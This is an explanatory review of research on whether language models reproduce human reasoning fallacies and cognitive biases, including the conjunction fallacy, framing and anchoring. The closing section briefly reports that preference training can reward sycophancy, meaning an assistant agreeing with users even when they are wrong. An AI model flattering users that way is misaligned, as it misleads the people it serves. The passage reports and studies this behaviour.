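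Predicting text does not by itself force a model to commit the fallacy. The words "Linda is a bank teller" must be at least as probable as any longer text that begins with them, so the probabilities a model gives to text automatically follow the conjunction rule. But when asked which statement is more probable, the model predicts a suitable answer instead of comparing these two probabilities. What it has learned about people, statistics and the everyday meaning of "probable" can all affect that prediction.

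A model that has learned this everyday meaning of "probability" might choose the feminist bank teller because it interpreted the question as most people do. Asking "how many?" should then correct the answer, but it could also correct an answer based on resemblance. A better test would use percentages throughout, as in the health survey, and avoid the word "probability". If the model still broke the rule on new examples, ambiguity about that word could not be the cause.

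## Do the mistakes of stronger models look more like human fallacies?

People judge Linda by resemblance, a useful method that goes wrong on one kind of question. Philipp Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, applies a similar idea to reasoning in general. In his *erotetic theory of reasoning* ("erotetic" means "about questions"), people reach good and bad conclusions by the same process. If so, a model could learn to commit fallacies from text full of good reasoning, and its mistakes should look more human as it gets better at imitating human thought.

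### How one process could produce both good reasoning and fallacies

According to the theory, people treat a statement that leaves several possibilities open as a question, and treat the next thing they learn as the answer. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, the first version of their study of 38 models, illustrate this with a card problem:

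- Either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.

Does it follow that Mary has an ace? In an unpublished experiment, 60% of people said yes. The theory explains their answer in three steps:

1. They hold two alternatives in mind, Mary's ace with somebody's king and John's queen with somebody's jack.
2. They learn that Sally has a king, which matches the first alternative and nothing in the second, so they drop the second.
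3. They read the conclusion off the alternative that remains, in which Mary has an ace.

The mistake is in the second step. Sally's king does not contradict the second alternative, because John could have a queen and another player a jack while Sally has a king and Mary has no ace.

The same steps give the right answer to an easier problem. If a hand with an ace always has a king, and this hand has an ace, then it has a king. The alternatives are a hand with both cards and a hand without an ace, and learning that there is an ace rules out the second. The steps therefore work when new information contradicts the alternatives it doesn't match, and fail when those alternatives don't settle whether the information is true.

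People can avoid the fallacy by raising another question before they use the new information. If they ask whether somebody might also have a king in John's case, they split that case into one version with a king and one without. The version with a king matches the new information about Sally, so they keep it. Koralus uses the term *erotetic equilibrium* for a judgement that no further question would change. Such judgements obey the rules of logic and probability, but reaching one often takes too much effort, so people stop early.

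*Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) concludes from this that a model which learned the human reasoning process from good examples would produce fallacies too, even if its training text contained far more good reasoning than bad. The fallacies would then be inherited from human cognition, and filtering out bad arguments would do little to prevent them. Better imitation of human common sense could make them more frequent.

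However, a correct conclusion does not show which process produced it. A person who drops every alternative that fails to match and a logician who drops only the contradicted ones both conclude that the hand has a king. If a text contained only correct reasoning, the logician's method would fit it at least as well as the fallible one. A model would learn the fallible method from such a text only if that method was easier to learn or took less computation, and the fallacy would then be partly a result of convergence. Real training text also contains many uncorrected fallacies, so a model could have learned the fallible method from examples of incorrect reasoning as well as correct reasoning.

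### Three generations of GPT

In March 2023, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a set of 61 problems about logic, probability and decisions, including the Linda problem. They posed each problem in two ways, one asking the model what followed and the other asking whether the conclusion predicted by the theory followed.

When the models had to produce a conclusion, they committed the predicted fallacies on 18%, 33% and 34% of the problems, from the oldest model to the newest. GPT-4 gave more correct answers than GPT-3 (64% versus 56%) as well as more humanlike wrong ones. But when the models only had to judge a conclusion, the fallacy rates were 18%, 23% and 20%, with no statistically significant change.

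One of GPT-4's answers closely resembled the process in the theory. The premises were that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden, and that Jane is kneeling by the fire. GPT-4 wrote that the first part of the statement must therefore be true, and concluded that Jane was looking at the TV. (A model's written explanation need not describe how it reached its answer.)

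The theory also suggests a remedy. On problems that had produced fallacies, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica told the models to turn each premise into a question and keep track of the alternatives. This corrected 14 of GPT-3.5's 17 fallacies, while a plain instruction to reason step by step corrected 4. But with GPT-4, the special instruction corrected 7 of 19 and the plain one 8, and with GPT-3 each corrected 4 of 8. If the models went wrong because they failed to raise further questions, the special instruction should have corrected more fallacies than the plain one in all three.

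Three models from one company cannot establish a trend, especially since OpenAI had not published how they differed. Most of the problems also repeated the wording of published experiments, so the models may have seen them in training.

### Testing 38 models on 383 new problems

The later study addressed both weaknesses. Richardson and colleagues, who include Koralus, used a program to generate 383 new problems. The program randomly altered standard inference patterns, combined them, and kept a problem only if the theory predicted a fallacious conclusion. The team then set the problems in invented worlds, such as a laboratory where an alchemist studies "cosmic dust" and "vital mercury", and asked 38 models what, if anything, followed.

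In one of the shorter problems, an astronomer knows that moon 2 either is or is not visible to the naked eye, and that either asteroid B or moon 2 is visible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet concluded that moon 2 is visible. This doesn't follow, because the first premise is true of any moon, and the second would also be true if only the asteroid were visible.

GPT-4.1-mini translated each answer into formal notation without seeing the premises, and a logic program checked whether the answer followed from them. The main measure was the *fallacy share*:

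fallacy share = wrong answers that match the predicted fallacy ÷ all wrong answers

Models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena tended to have a higher fallacy share, with a rank correlation of 0.36. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would arise about 3% of the time. In a straight-line fit, ratings accounted for about 13% of the variation in fallacy share. A model's rating did not correlate with how many problems it got right.

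Richardson and colleagues belong to Oxford's Laboratory for Human-Centered AI (HAILab). On its web page about the research, *Humans In Humans Out*, the lab reports that models' mistakes increasingly resemble human fallacies as the models improve. That is accurate if it refers to the proportion of mistakes that resemble fallacies, but a reader could easily take it to mean that better models commit more fallacies.

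### A larger share does not mean more fallacies

The fallacy share is the proportion of a model's errors that are humanlike fallacies, so it can rise even if the number of fallacies doesn't. For example, if an older model makes 100 errors and a newer one makes 60, and 30 of each model's errors are humanlike fallacies, the share rises from 30% to 50% only because the newer model makes 40 fewer errors of other kinds.

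Something very similar happened in the 2023 study when the models had to judge conclusions. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Judging a conclusion, 61 problems | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 32 | 29 | 17 |
| Predicted fallacies among them | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Fallacy share | 34% | 48% | 71% |

The share of errors that were human-like fallacies doubled, while the number of these fallacies hardly changed. In most of the errors that disappeared, an older model had probably rejected a valid conclusion.

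This explanation fits the study of 38 models less well, because higher-rated models did not make fewer errors overall. Richardson and colleagues also found no statistically significant relationship between a model's rating and its number of fallacies. But estimates based on their published figures for the premise-order test give an average of about 72 fallacies for the 19 higher-rated models and about 46 for the 19 lower-rated ones. The number of fallacies may therefore increase with rating, though it varied enormously among models with similar ratings.

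| Model | Arena rating | Predicted fallacies on 383 problems (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 1008 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 1068 | 26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 1106 | 104 |
| o1-mini | 1304 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1393 | 110 |
| GPT-4.5 | 1398 | 25 |

Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo released less than three months apart differed by a factor of four. General capability can hardly have changed that much between them, so details of post-training or answering style must matter a great deal.

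The 38 models gave an average of about 227 wrong answers, of which about 59, or roughly a quarter, were fallacies the theory predicted. That is far more than we would expect if wrong answers were random, because a model that has to write its own conclusion can go wrong in many ways. But most of the errors did not match the theory's prediction, even on problems chosen to provoke the fallacy.

### What else could raise the fallacy share

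The program kept only problems with a predicted fallacy, so the study cannot show whether stronger models also follow the theory more closely when it predicts a correct answer. Both must be true for the thesis to hold, since it attributes fallacies and correct answers to the same process. The 2023 problems included both kinds, but there were only 61.

The selection also favours models that give definite answers, because the program required every predicted conclusion to be a single possibility, with no "or" in it. A weak model that loses track of five premises may write something garbled, which counts as an error but not as a fallacy. A stronger model that follows the premises and jumps to a definite conclusion is more likely to match the prediction. Its fallacy share would rise because it understands the premises better, whether or not it reasons by asking and answering questions.

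A model could produce some of the same answers by following a much simpler rule of repeating any claim that appears twice. In the astronomer's problem, both premises include the claim that moon 2 is visible, so this rule would produce the predicted fallacy. Reading the answers, Richardson and colleagues noticed that models often fixated on repeated objects. They take this as support for the theory, but they did not compare the theory's predictions with those of a simple repetition rule.

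An answer counted as correct if it followed from the premises, so a model could score well by restating a premise or replying that nothing followed. Caution would therefore improve the score as much as skill would, which may help explain why a model's rating did not predict how many problems it got right.

The models also had little opportunity to think. The published examples include an instruction to answer immediately, and reasoning models had a budget of 2,400 tokens. According to the theory, people commit these fallacies when they stop before raising enough questions, so a hurried test should produce many of them. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, committed only about two fallacies. One model is weak evidence, but its result suggests that the other models' fallacies may reflect quick answering more than what the models can work out. If fallacies disappear with more thinking, a capability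 limit would explain them better than an ingrained habit.

Arena ratings depend on human approval, but this is the smaller problem, because the fallacy share also rose with average scores on HELM, a collection of standard tests. The more serious problem is that 22 of the 38 models came from three companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Models from the same company are not independent observations, so the evidence for a trend is weaker than the 3% figure implies.

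### Does reversing the premises prevent the fallacy?

The theory predicts that the order of the premises matters, although it makes no logical difference. If people hear that Sally has a king before they hear the two alternatives, they have no question for it to answer, so they should be less likely to drop an alternative. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica cite an experiment in which people committed this type of fallacy less often when the premises came in reverse order. They also found one example of the same effect in GPT-4.

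Richardson and colleagues tested this on all 38 of their models. Reversing the premises turned 20% to 88% of fallacies into correct answers, depending on the model, and the effect was statistically significant for 27 of them. If this result holds up, it is more specific evidence for the theory than the correlation with capability, because a general tendency to make mistakes would not depend on the order of the premises.

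But some fallacies would disappear even if the researchers asked the same questions again in the same order. Suppose a model commits the fallacy half the time on each of 100 problems, whatever the order. It will commit about 50 fallacies on the first run. On the second run, it will avoid the fallacy on about 25 of those 50 problems, so reversing the order will seem to have prevented half of the original fallacies. It will also commit about 25 new fallacies on the other 50 problems, but a count of prevented fallacies leaves these out.

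Richardson and colleagues report no rerun in the original order, so the size of the real effect is unknown. In their printed example, the story also changed, from psychic abilities in the original problem to engineered organisms in the reversed one. If other problems changed in the same way, some of the improvement could have come from the new stories.

### Stronger models can also become less human

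Research on reading shows that a model which predicts human text better does not always resemble people more closely, although the inheritance thesis assumes that it will. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, used recordings of people's eye movements, including those of 470 people who read short passages. People generally spend longer on a word they did not expect, so researchers can use a model's loss on a word to predict how long people will look at it.

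Models that predict text better also predict human reading times better, but only up to a point, after which the fit gets worse. Earlier research on the Pythia models found that the fit peaked after about 2 billion of their 300 billion training tokens.

Michaelov and Levy attribute this to the speed of reading. People usually look at a word for less than a quarter of a second, which leaves little time to combine it with everything they have read so far. Reading times therefore depend largely on how common a word is and which word came just before it. Models learn these patterns early in training, then learn longer ones that help them predict text but make their predictions less like a human reader's. In almost every comparison, a model fitted reading times best when its predictions were closest to those based on counts of short word sequences.

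This result concerns reading times, not reasoning errors, so it does not contradict the finding about fallacies. Michaelov and Levy also note that stronger models do better on some other measures of how people process language. Because a model can become more human in one respect and less human in another, a trend in fallacies has to be tested separately.

### What the tests of 2026 add

Researchers have given several reasoning tests to both people and more recent models, though none of these tests used the erotetic theory. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models questions about everyday events. For example, if the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, does the soup get warmer or colder? The soup gets colder, but people and models often got this wrong.

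People answered 71% of the questions correctly, GPT-5.2 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%. Gemma 4 12B got only 61% right but best matched the pattern of human answers. The two studies measured different things, so this result may not contradict the idea that stronger models make more humanlike mistakes. Each question here had one right and one wrong option, so resemblance depended on which questions a model got wrong. A model that rarely errs cannot closely match people who err often, though its few mistakes might still be on the questions that people find hardest.

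Studdiford and Lupyan also disturbed the activity of individual units inside models. Units that responded to a question's content contributed more to the models' resemblance to people than units that responded to its abstract structure. But the erotetic theory makes the same prediction whether a problem is about playing cards or alchemy. The resemblance in everyday reasoning therefore seems to come from something other than the process Koralus describes, although logic puzzles could work differently.

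Other tests found clear differences between people and models. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 313 people in four languages. When people hear that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and that he has not mowed it, they usually conclude that he did not get the money. This does not follow in strict logic, since he could have earned it some other way, but it is a sensible reading of the offer. Some models kept to the strict logic and missed the conversational meaning, while others applied one interpretation to every kind of "if" sentence. Models built for reasoning did not interpret the sentences any more like people than the other models did.

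Models and people made different kinds of errors on riddles. When Fascendini and colleagues removed the trick from familiar riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors came from looking for a clever solution that was no longer needed. People's most common mistake on the genuine riddles was to take the question literally.

Reasoning models' mistakes most resembled people's on puzzles with coloured grids, in which the solver has to work out a hidden rule from a few examples. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) had an AI edit the program for the correct rule until the program produced a particular wrong answer. This worked for about half the wrong answers studied, from people and models alike. The edited programs suggested that people and models often settle for a rule that is too simple or explains only some of the examples.

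LeGris and colleagues included a check that the fallacy studies lacked. Because editing tends to shorten programs anyway, they ran the same procedure on correct answers. On one half of the puzzles, programs for correct answers became 5.2% shorter, compared with 19.1% for people's wrong answers, so the method alone does not explain the simplification. However, the procedure can only find errors close to the correct rule, so it leaves out about half the mistakes, which might be less alike.

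The order of the examples affected people more strongly and more consistently than it affected models. Of the human errors that fitted only some of the examples, about 41% fitted just the first one or first few. How much the models simplified varied with their reasoning effort. We would expect any solver with limited time to settle for a rule that seems good enough, so these shared errors are at least as likely to come from convergence as from inheritance.

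No one seems to have published a test of the erotetic theory itself on the models of 2026. Richardson and colleagues tested no models newer than early 2025, and they excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest, because their software could not interpret more than a fifth of its answers. HAILab has released its problem generator, so other researchers could give newer models fresh problems and enough time to reason. They would need to repeat each problem in its original order as well as in reversed order, include problems that the theory predicts people will get right, and report the number of fallacies alongside the share.

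## Do models' judgement biases run in the human direction?

Unlike logic puzzles and riddles, many decisions have no right answer, such as how much a manager should spend on a project or how long a sentence a court should impose. Psychologists study errors in such judgements by changing a detail that should make no difference and measuring how much people's answers change. A *cognitive bias* is a systematic shift of this kind.

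A bias inherited from people should usually shift a model's answers in the same direction as people's. If a model chose an operation more often when told how many patients die than when told how many survive, it would be just as sensitive to wording as people are, but it would have the opposite bias.

### Human mistakes that came and went

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 twelve well-known problems from psychology. The model made the usual human choice on the Linda problem and gave the tempting wrong answer to three short arithmetic puzzles. Binz and Schulz classed all twelve of its answers as humanlike, but six of them were correct. Because correct answers also counted as humanlike, a flawless reasoner would have got the same score.

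GPT-3 made errors that few people would make when Binz and Schulz slightly changed the problems they gave it. One problem says that 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green. When asked for the probability that the cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. In a separate test with gambles, it showed three of six known human biases, including framing.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), GPT-3.5 committed the conjunction fallacy more often than people did, in 18 of 20 trials compared with 10 of 20.

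In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) followed one type of error across ten OpenAI models. They wrote 150 new puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. Many people say 30 days, but the answer is 59.

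| | Correct | Obvious wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest models gave the obvious wrong answer less than 5% of the time, because they mostly failed to understand the question. The error appeared as models grew, then disappeared in the ChatGPT models. The same thing happened with 50 trick questions that required general knowledge instead of arithmetic.

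Hagendorff and colleagues interpret these results with *dual-process theory*, which divides human thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (System 2). In people, the obvious but wrong answer usually comes from System 1, and System 2 can correct it. A model that answers at once resembles System 1, and writing out its steps gives it something like System 2.

The experiment only partly supports this analogy. Telling GPT-3 to use algebra cut its obvious but wrong answers from 80% to 29%, but its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because it made more mistakes of other kinds. ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right when told to answer without explaining its reasoning, possibly because it had learned from similar puzzles in training. GPT-3 improved quickly when the prompt included solved examples. On one type of puzzle, two examples raised its score from 2% to 92%.

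### When belief sways logic

Some humanlike shifts in judgement are useful outside the laboratory. Most people see that if all students read, and some people who read are professors, it does not follow that some students are professors. But they often accept an equally invalid argument if its conclusion is believable, such as that some students write essays. Psychologists call this a *content effect*.

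In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems of this kind and gave them to people and to several models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. Believable conclusions made both people and models more likely to call an argument valid. The models also tended to fail on the same individual arguments as people, even among arguments of the same type.

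This match is consistent with convergence as well as inheritance. Believable conclusions are true more often than unbelievable ones, so any system that has learned about the world can improve its guesses by considering how believable a conclusion is.

Lampinen and colleagues found that large models did better than people on another task, the Wason selection task, and made a different pattern of mistakes. In this task, people see four cards and choose which ones to turn over to test a rule, such as that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Many people turn over the card showing 3, which cannot disprove the rule, and ignore the card showing 7, which can. Both models and people did better when the rule described a realistic situation.

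### A score that records direction

The most direct test of direction in recent models comes from Kraishan, who took 30 short management scenarios from an existing benchmark, five for each of six biases. Besides anchoring and framing, they covered:

- *loss aversion*, giving losses more weight than equal gains
- *escalation of commitment*, continuing with a failing project because of what it has already cost
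- *availability*, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind
- *confirmation bias*, favouring evidence that fits an existing belief

Every scenario had a control version and a treatment version, which added the detail meant to cause the bias. Seven models from four companies answered by choosing a point on a scale. Kraishan repeated each question ten times, making 12,350 calls to the models in all, and calculated a signed score:

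s = k × (treatment mean − control mean) ÷ (n − 1)

Here n is the number of points on the scale, and k is +1 if the bias is expected to raise people's answers and −1 if it is expected to lower them. Suppose a model's average answer on an 11-point scale is 5 in the control version and 7 in the treatment version. The score is (7 − 5) ÷ 10, or +0.2, if the bias is expected to raise people's answers, and −0.2 if it is expected to lower them.

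Studies that leave out k are harder to interpret. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that scenarios from the same benchmark lowered three older models' answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. Because these are raw changes, they do not show whether people's answers would have moved in the same way.

| Bias | Average signed score | Models with a negative average | Direction reliable across the five scenarios? |
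|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | 0 of 7 | Yes, human |
| Framing | −0.34 | 7 of 7 | Yes, reversed |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | 7 of 7 | No |
| Confirmation | −0.14 | 7 of 7 | No |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.07 | 7 of 7 | No |
| Availability | −0.04 | 6 of 7 | No |

Of the six biases, only anchoring ran in the human direction. Four others leaned in the opposite direction in every model, and availability was close to zero.

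### Does longer reasoning reduce these biases?

If extra reasoning worked like System 2, it should bring the scores closer to zero. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a similar non-reasoning model, or with the same model with reasoning switched off. The average shift, ignoring direction, was 0.03 larger with reasoning, a difference that could easily be chance. No model's shifts became reliably smaller as it reasoned for longer. In Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, the signed scores moved slightly further from the human direction.

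Kraishan tried a much simpler measure, telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before they answered. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but on average by only about a tenth of the original effect, and with so few scenarios the reduction could be due to chance.

However, the models reasoned only briefly. Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 620 tokens on average even when allowed 8,192, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 on any scenario. Newer models often use several times as many on a hard logic problem. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that a little more reasoning reduces bias, but it did not test prolonged reasoning.

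Reasoning helps with some decisions under uncertainty. In *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, extended reasoning greatly improved how well models drew conclusions from evidence, but only modestly improved how well they collected it. Reasoning may help most when a model can calculate an answer and check it, and a management scenario with no correct answer gives the model little to check.

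### How firm are the reversals?

With five scenarios per bias, one or two unusual ones can change the result. Results varied so much across the loss-aversion scenarios that the plausible range for the average ran from −0.91 to slightly above zero.

The loss-aversion result has another problem. Kraishan notes that someone who always chose the option with the best average payoff would also get a negative score. That person would score zero if the two versions of a scenario differed only in an irrelevant detail, because they would answer both the same way. Some of the apparent reversal may therefore be a sensible response to a real difference between the versions.

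Agreement among seven models is also weaker evidence than it seems. Kraishan points out that chance in the choice of scenarios would not make every model lean the same way. But a wrong value of k would, because it would reverse the sign for all of them. The benchmark's creators had reported that models generally showed the human biases. Giving the same 30 scenarios to people would settle whether k is right.

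The direction of a bias can easily change from one version of a problem to another. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that makes fast decisions and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. They asked it to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same average result. In the original version of a classic problem, describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability of the gamble by 34 percentage points, which is the human direction. In a new version, describing them as losses lowered it by 11 points. Jev almost always chose the certain outcome, so looking only at its choices would have missed both effects.

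### Conjunction errors in GPT-5

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, used data from 553 Americans who had estimated the chances of various results shortly before the 2020 presidential election. They gave GPT-5 the same questions 553 times, each time telling it to answer as someone with the age, sex, education and home state of one of the participants.

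People broke the conjunction rule in 58.5% of their judgements, and GPT-5 did so in 18.8%. Breaking the rule means, for example, judging a Biden victory in both Ohio and Michigan to be more probable than a Biden victory in Ohio.

People and GPT-5 also made different kinds of errors. In 37% of the human errors, people gave the combined event a higher probability than *either* of its parts, compared with only 0.5% of GPT-5's errors. When people estimated the chances of Trump and Biden winning the same state, the sum of the two estimates differed from 100% by an average of 25 percentage points, while GPT-5's estimates almost always added up to 100%.

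Some of the human errors probably come from careless guesses. If someone picked three probabilities at random for two events and their combination, the combination would be higher than at least one of the events two thirds of the time, and higher than both one third of the time. The human error rates are not far below these. GPT-5 rated the combination above both events far less often, so random guessing is a poor explanation for its mistakes. Imannezhad and colleagues conclude that its errors are qualitatively different from people's.

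The set-up may have affected the figures. GPT-5 could see only its last seven answers, which made it harder to stay consistent, and it may have known who won the election. The questions also gave no character sketch like Linda's, so the results do not show whether GPT-5 judges probability by resemblance.

### What the newest models do

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports tests from October and November 2026 on models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. One test used new characters like Linda, such as Tomasz, who hikes every weekend and records every bird he sees. The models estimated the probability that he drives a long-haul truck and the probability that he both drives one and belongs to a birdwatching club.

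On average, Sonnet 5.5 rated such combinations as less probable than the unlikely statement alone, as the conjunction rule requires. But when Jhang had the models judge the statements in separate conversations rather than together, the combination's rating rose relative to the single statement's, by about 2.5 percentage points in GPT-6.1 Sol and 2.3 in Sonnet 5.5. The description seems to influence the models somewhat when they cannot compare the two statements directly.

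After people learn how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how probable they would have thought it beforehand. In a test of this hindsight bias, Jhang told two models the outcome and asked them to set it aside and judge from the original situation alone. Unlike people, both models gave the outcome a lower probability than when they had not been told it. After allowing for chance, the reduction was at least 1.2 points in GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.8 points in Sonnet 5.5. The planned test was only for the human direction, so Jhang treats this result as descriptive.

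Studies disagree on how susceptible models are to anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Jhang cites two studies in which reasoning models were less susceptible and another in which stronger GPT models remained susceptible even when told to ignore the number. In the new tests, models estimated factual quantities after seeing a number that supposedly came from a random generator. The effect was scored from 0, if the number had no influence, to 1, if the estimates moved in full proportion to it. The small model Qwen3-8B averaged about 0.95, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 were only slightly affected.

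The conflict may come partly from what the models already know. GPT-6.1 Sol knew so many of the answers that Jhang dropped the planned anchoring tests and only described the results. An arbitrary number has little influence on an answer the model can recall. Kraishan's experiment used management scenarios that required estimates no model could recall, and all seven models showed anchoring.

Jev's results fit this explanation. Imperatrice and colleagues asked it to sentence a shoplifter after telling it the total of two dice. A total of 9 instead of 3 raised the average sentence by 0.3 months. In the human experiment that inspired the test, the same change raised sentences by about 2.5 months.

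### The same direction can hide a different pattern

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified criminal cases that legal professionals and lay people in Poland had already judged. Each case had one passage of incriminating evidence and one of exonerating evidence, presented in either order. The models and the people rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10, either after each passage or only after both. The table shows how much higher the average final rating was when the incriminating evidence came last.

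| | One rating at the end | An earlier rating as well |
|---|---|---|
| People | +0.84 | +1.77 |
| GPT-4o | +1.23 | +1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.23 | +0.60 |

People and models all moved in the same direction, and when GPT-4o gave two ratings, its results looked almost exactly like people's. But giving an earlier rating made people respond more strongly to whatever they read last, so their final ratings went up when the incriminating evidence came last and down when the exonerating evidence did. In GPT-4o, the earlier rating raised the final one in both orders, by 1.3 and 0.7 points. GPT-5.2 was closer to the human pattern, although its shifts were much smaller.

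A bias that runs in the same direction in models and humans is therefore only modest evidence of a shared cause. This is especially true of anchoring, because a model that treats any number in its prompt as a possible clue will shift its answer towards that number, whether or not it learned to do this from people.

### Three explanations for a reversal

Kraishan suggests that post-training may have overcorrected the models. Developers reward answers that seem rational, so a model that started with a human bias could learn to resist it too strongly. The hindsight test offers some support. When Jhang removed the instruction to set the outcome aside, Sonnet 5.5's estimates rose by 3.9 points, towards the human bias, so the instruction had evidently pushed them down.

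Overcorrection would fit the inheritance thesis, because it requires a human bias to correct. It would also show that training can change an inherited bias without making the model less capable. But it does not explain why anchoring survived, since anchoring is as well known as framing. Itzhak and colleagues' finding that biases mostly stay with the base model also counts against overcorrection, though they tested older models. If overcorrection is the cause, base models should show the human bias, and post-training should reverse it.

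A second possibility is that the models recognize a textbook test. Imperatrice and colleagues found the clearest sign of this in Jev, which answered a well-known conjunction problem correctly all 500 times but got an edited version wrong all 500 times. In 30 other scenarios, it was wrong 54% of the time. They caution that this does not prove Jev memorized the original.

If a model recognized familiar problems, the inheritance thesis would be harder to test, because the model could have a human bias that didn't show on them. But recognition explains correct answers better than reversed ones. A model that recognized a framing problem should give the same answer to both wordings. In Jev's framing results, answers instead shifted in the human direction on the familiar version and in the opposite direction on the new one.

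The third explanation is that models respond to the same details as people do, but through a different process. GPT-5's unusual conjunction errors and GPT-4o's response to an earlier rating are both evidence for this. If a different process also causes the reversals, the models did not inherit those biases by learning to decide as people do.

Models could still have learned the reversed pattern from human writing. Books and articles describe how people decide, but they also advise people on how to decide better. People often gamble to avoid a loss, while much financial advice recommends caution when there is a lot to lose. A model that learned from the advice might avoid the gamble when a question mentions losses, as Jev did in the new version of the framing problem.

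## How could human errors enter a model, and can they be taken out?

A model could learn a bias from what people write or from which answers they approve of. It could also develop a humanlike bias without copying anyone, because of its design or through convergence. Sycophancy is a good test case because researchers have followed it through the stages of training and tried to remove it from finished models.

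### What models take from text

Researchers can test whether human text causes a bias by training a model on more of that text. In *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023), researchers further trained language models on tweets by American partisans, and the models picked up the biases in the tweets. This shows that text can transfer a bias to a model, but not how much of an ordinary model's bias comes from its training text.

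Text that correctly describes a bias as a mistake may also spread it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen what other people had done, and the models followed the crowd even when those choices clearly did not reveal what the people preferred. Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that scientific papers about human biases could become self-fulfilling when models learn from them.

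The data swap by Itzhak and colleagues, in which biases mostly stayed with the base model, also shows that a base model can carry a bias it does not yet display. One of their 32 measures was belief bias, which is how much a conclusion's believability affects judgements of logic. On valid arguments, the base versions of OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. After their original post-training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored +0.50. When the researchers swapped the post-training data, most versions of OLMo stayed negative and most versions of T5 stayed positive. Something in each base model seems to have determined whether post-training would make its score negative or positive.

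The overall pattern was weaker than this example suggests. On a measure where 1 means completely separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping the models by base model scored 0.10, and grouping them by post-training data scored 0.03. The result also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, whose designs are much more alike than those of OLMo and T5. That makes architecture a less likely cause, but the two base models still differed in more than the text they were trained on.

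### Order effects without human examples

People tend to remember the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle. Psychologists call these the primacy and recency effects, and language models show both. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) found the primacy effect even in networks whose training prevented them from inheriting a human bias.

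A network's design can produce a recency effect. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) studies a model that carries forward a running summary of what it has read, and the influence of earlier input on that summary decays exponentially. If a token's influence shrinks by 1% at each step, a token 100 places back retains 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its original influence. People also have limited memory for what they have just read, so this is a plausible case of convergence.

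In a transformer, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, which favours the start of a text. If every token in a 1,000-token text spreads one unit of attention equally over the tokens available to it, the first token receives 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5 units, while the last receives 0.001. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* instead attributes primacy in transformers to their data or task, on the grounds that the architecture has no built-in sense of order. But the arithmetic suggests that one-way reading can create a preference for early tokens before any training, although training may strengthen or weaken it.

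### How approval can reward agreement

Many developers train a *preference model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the assistant to give answers that the model rates highly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues showing that people and preference models both rate answers higher when they affirm the user. Training can therefore reward the assistant for agreeing with users even when they are wrong.

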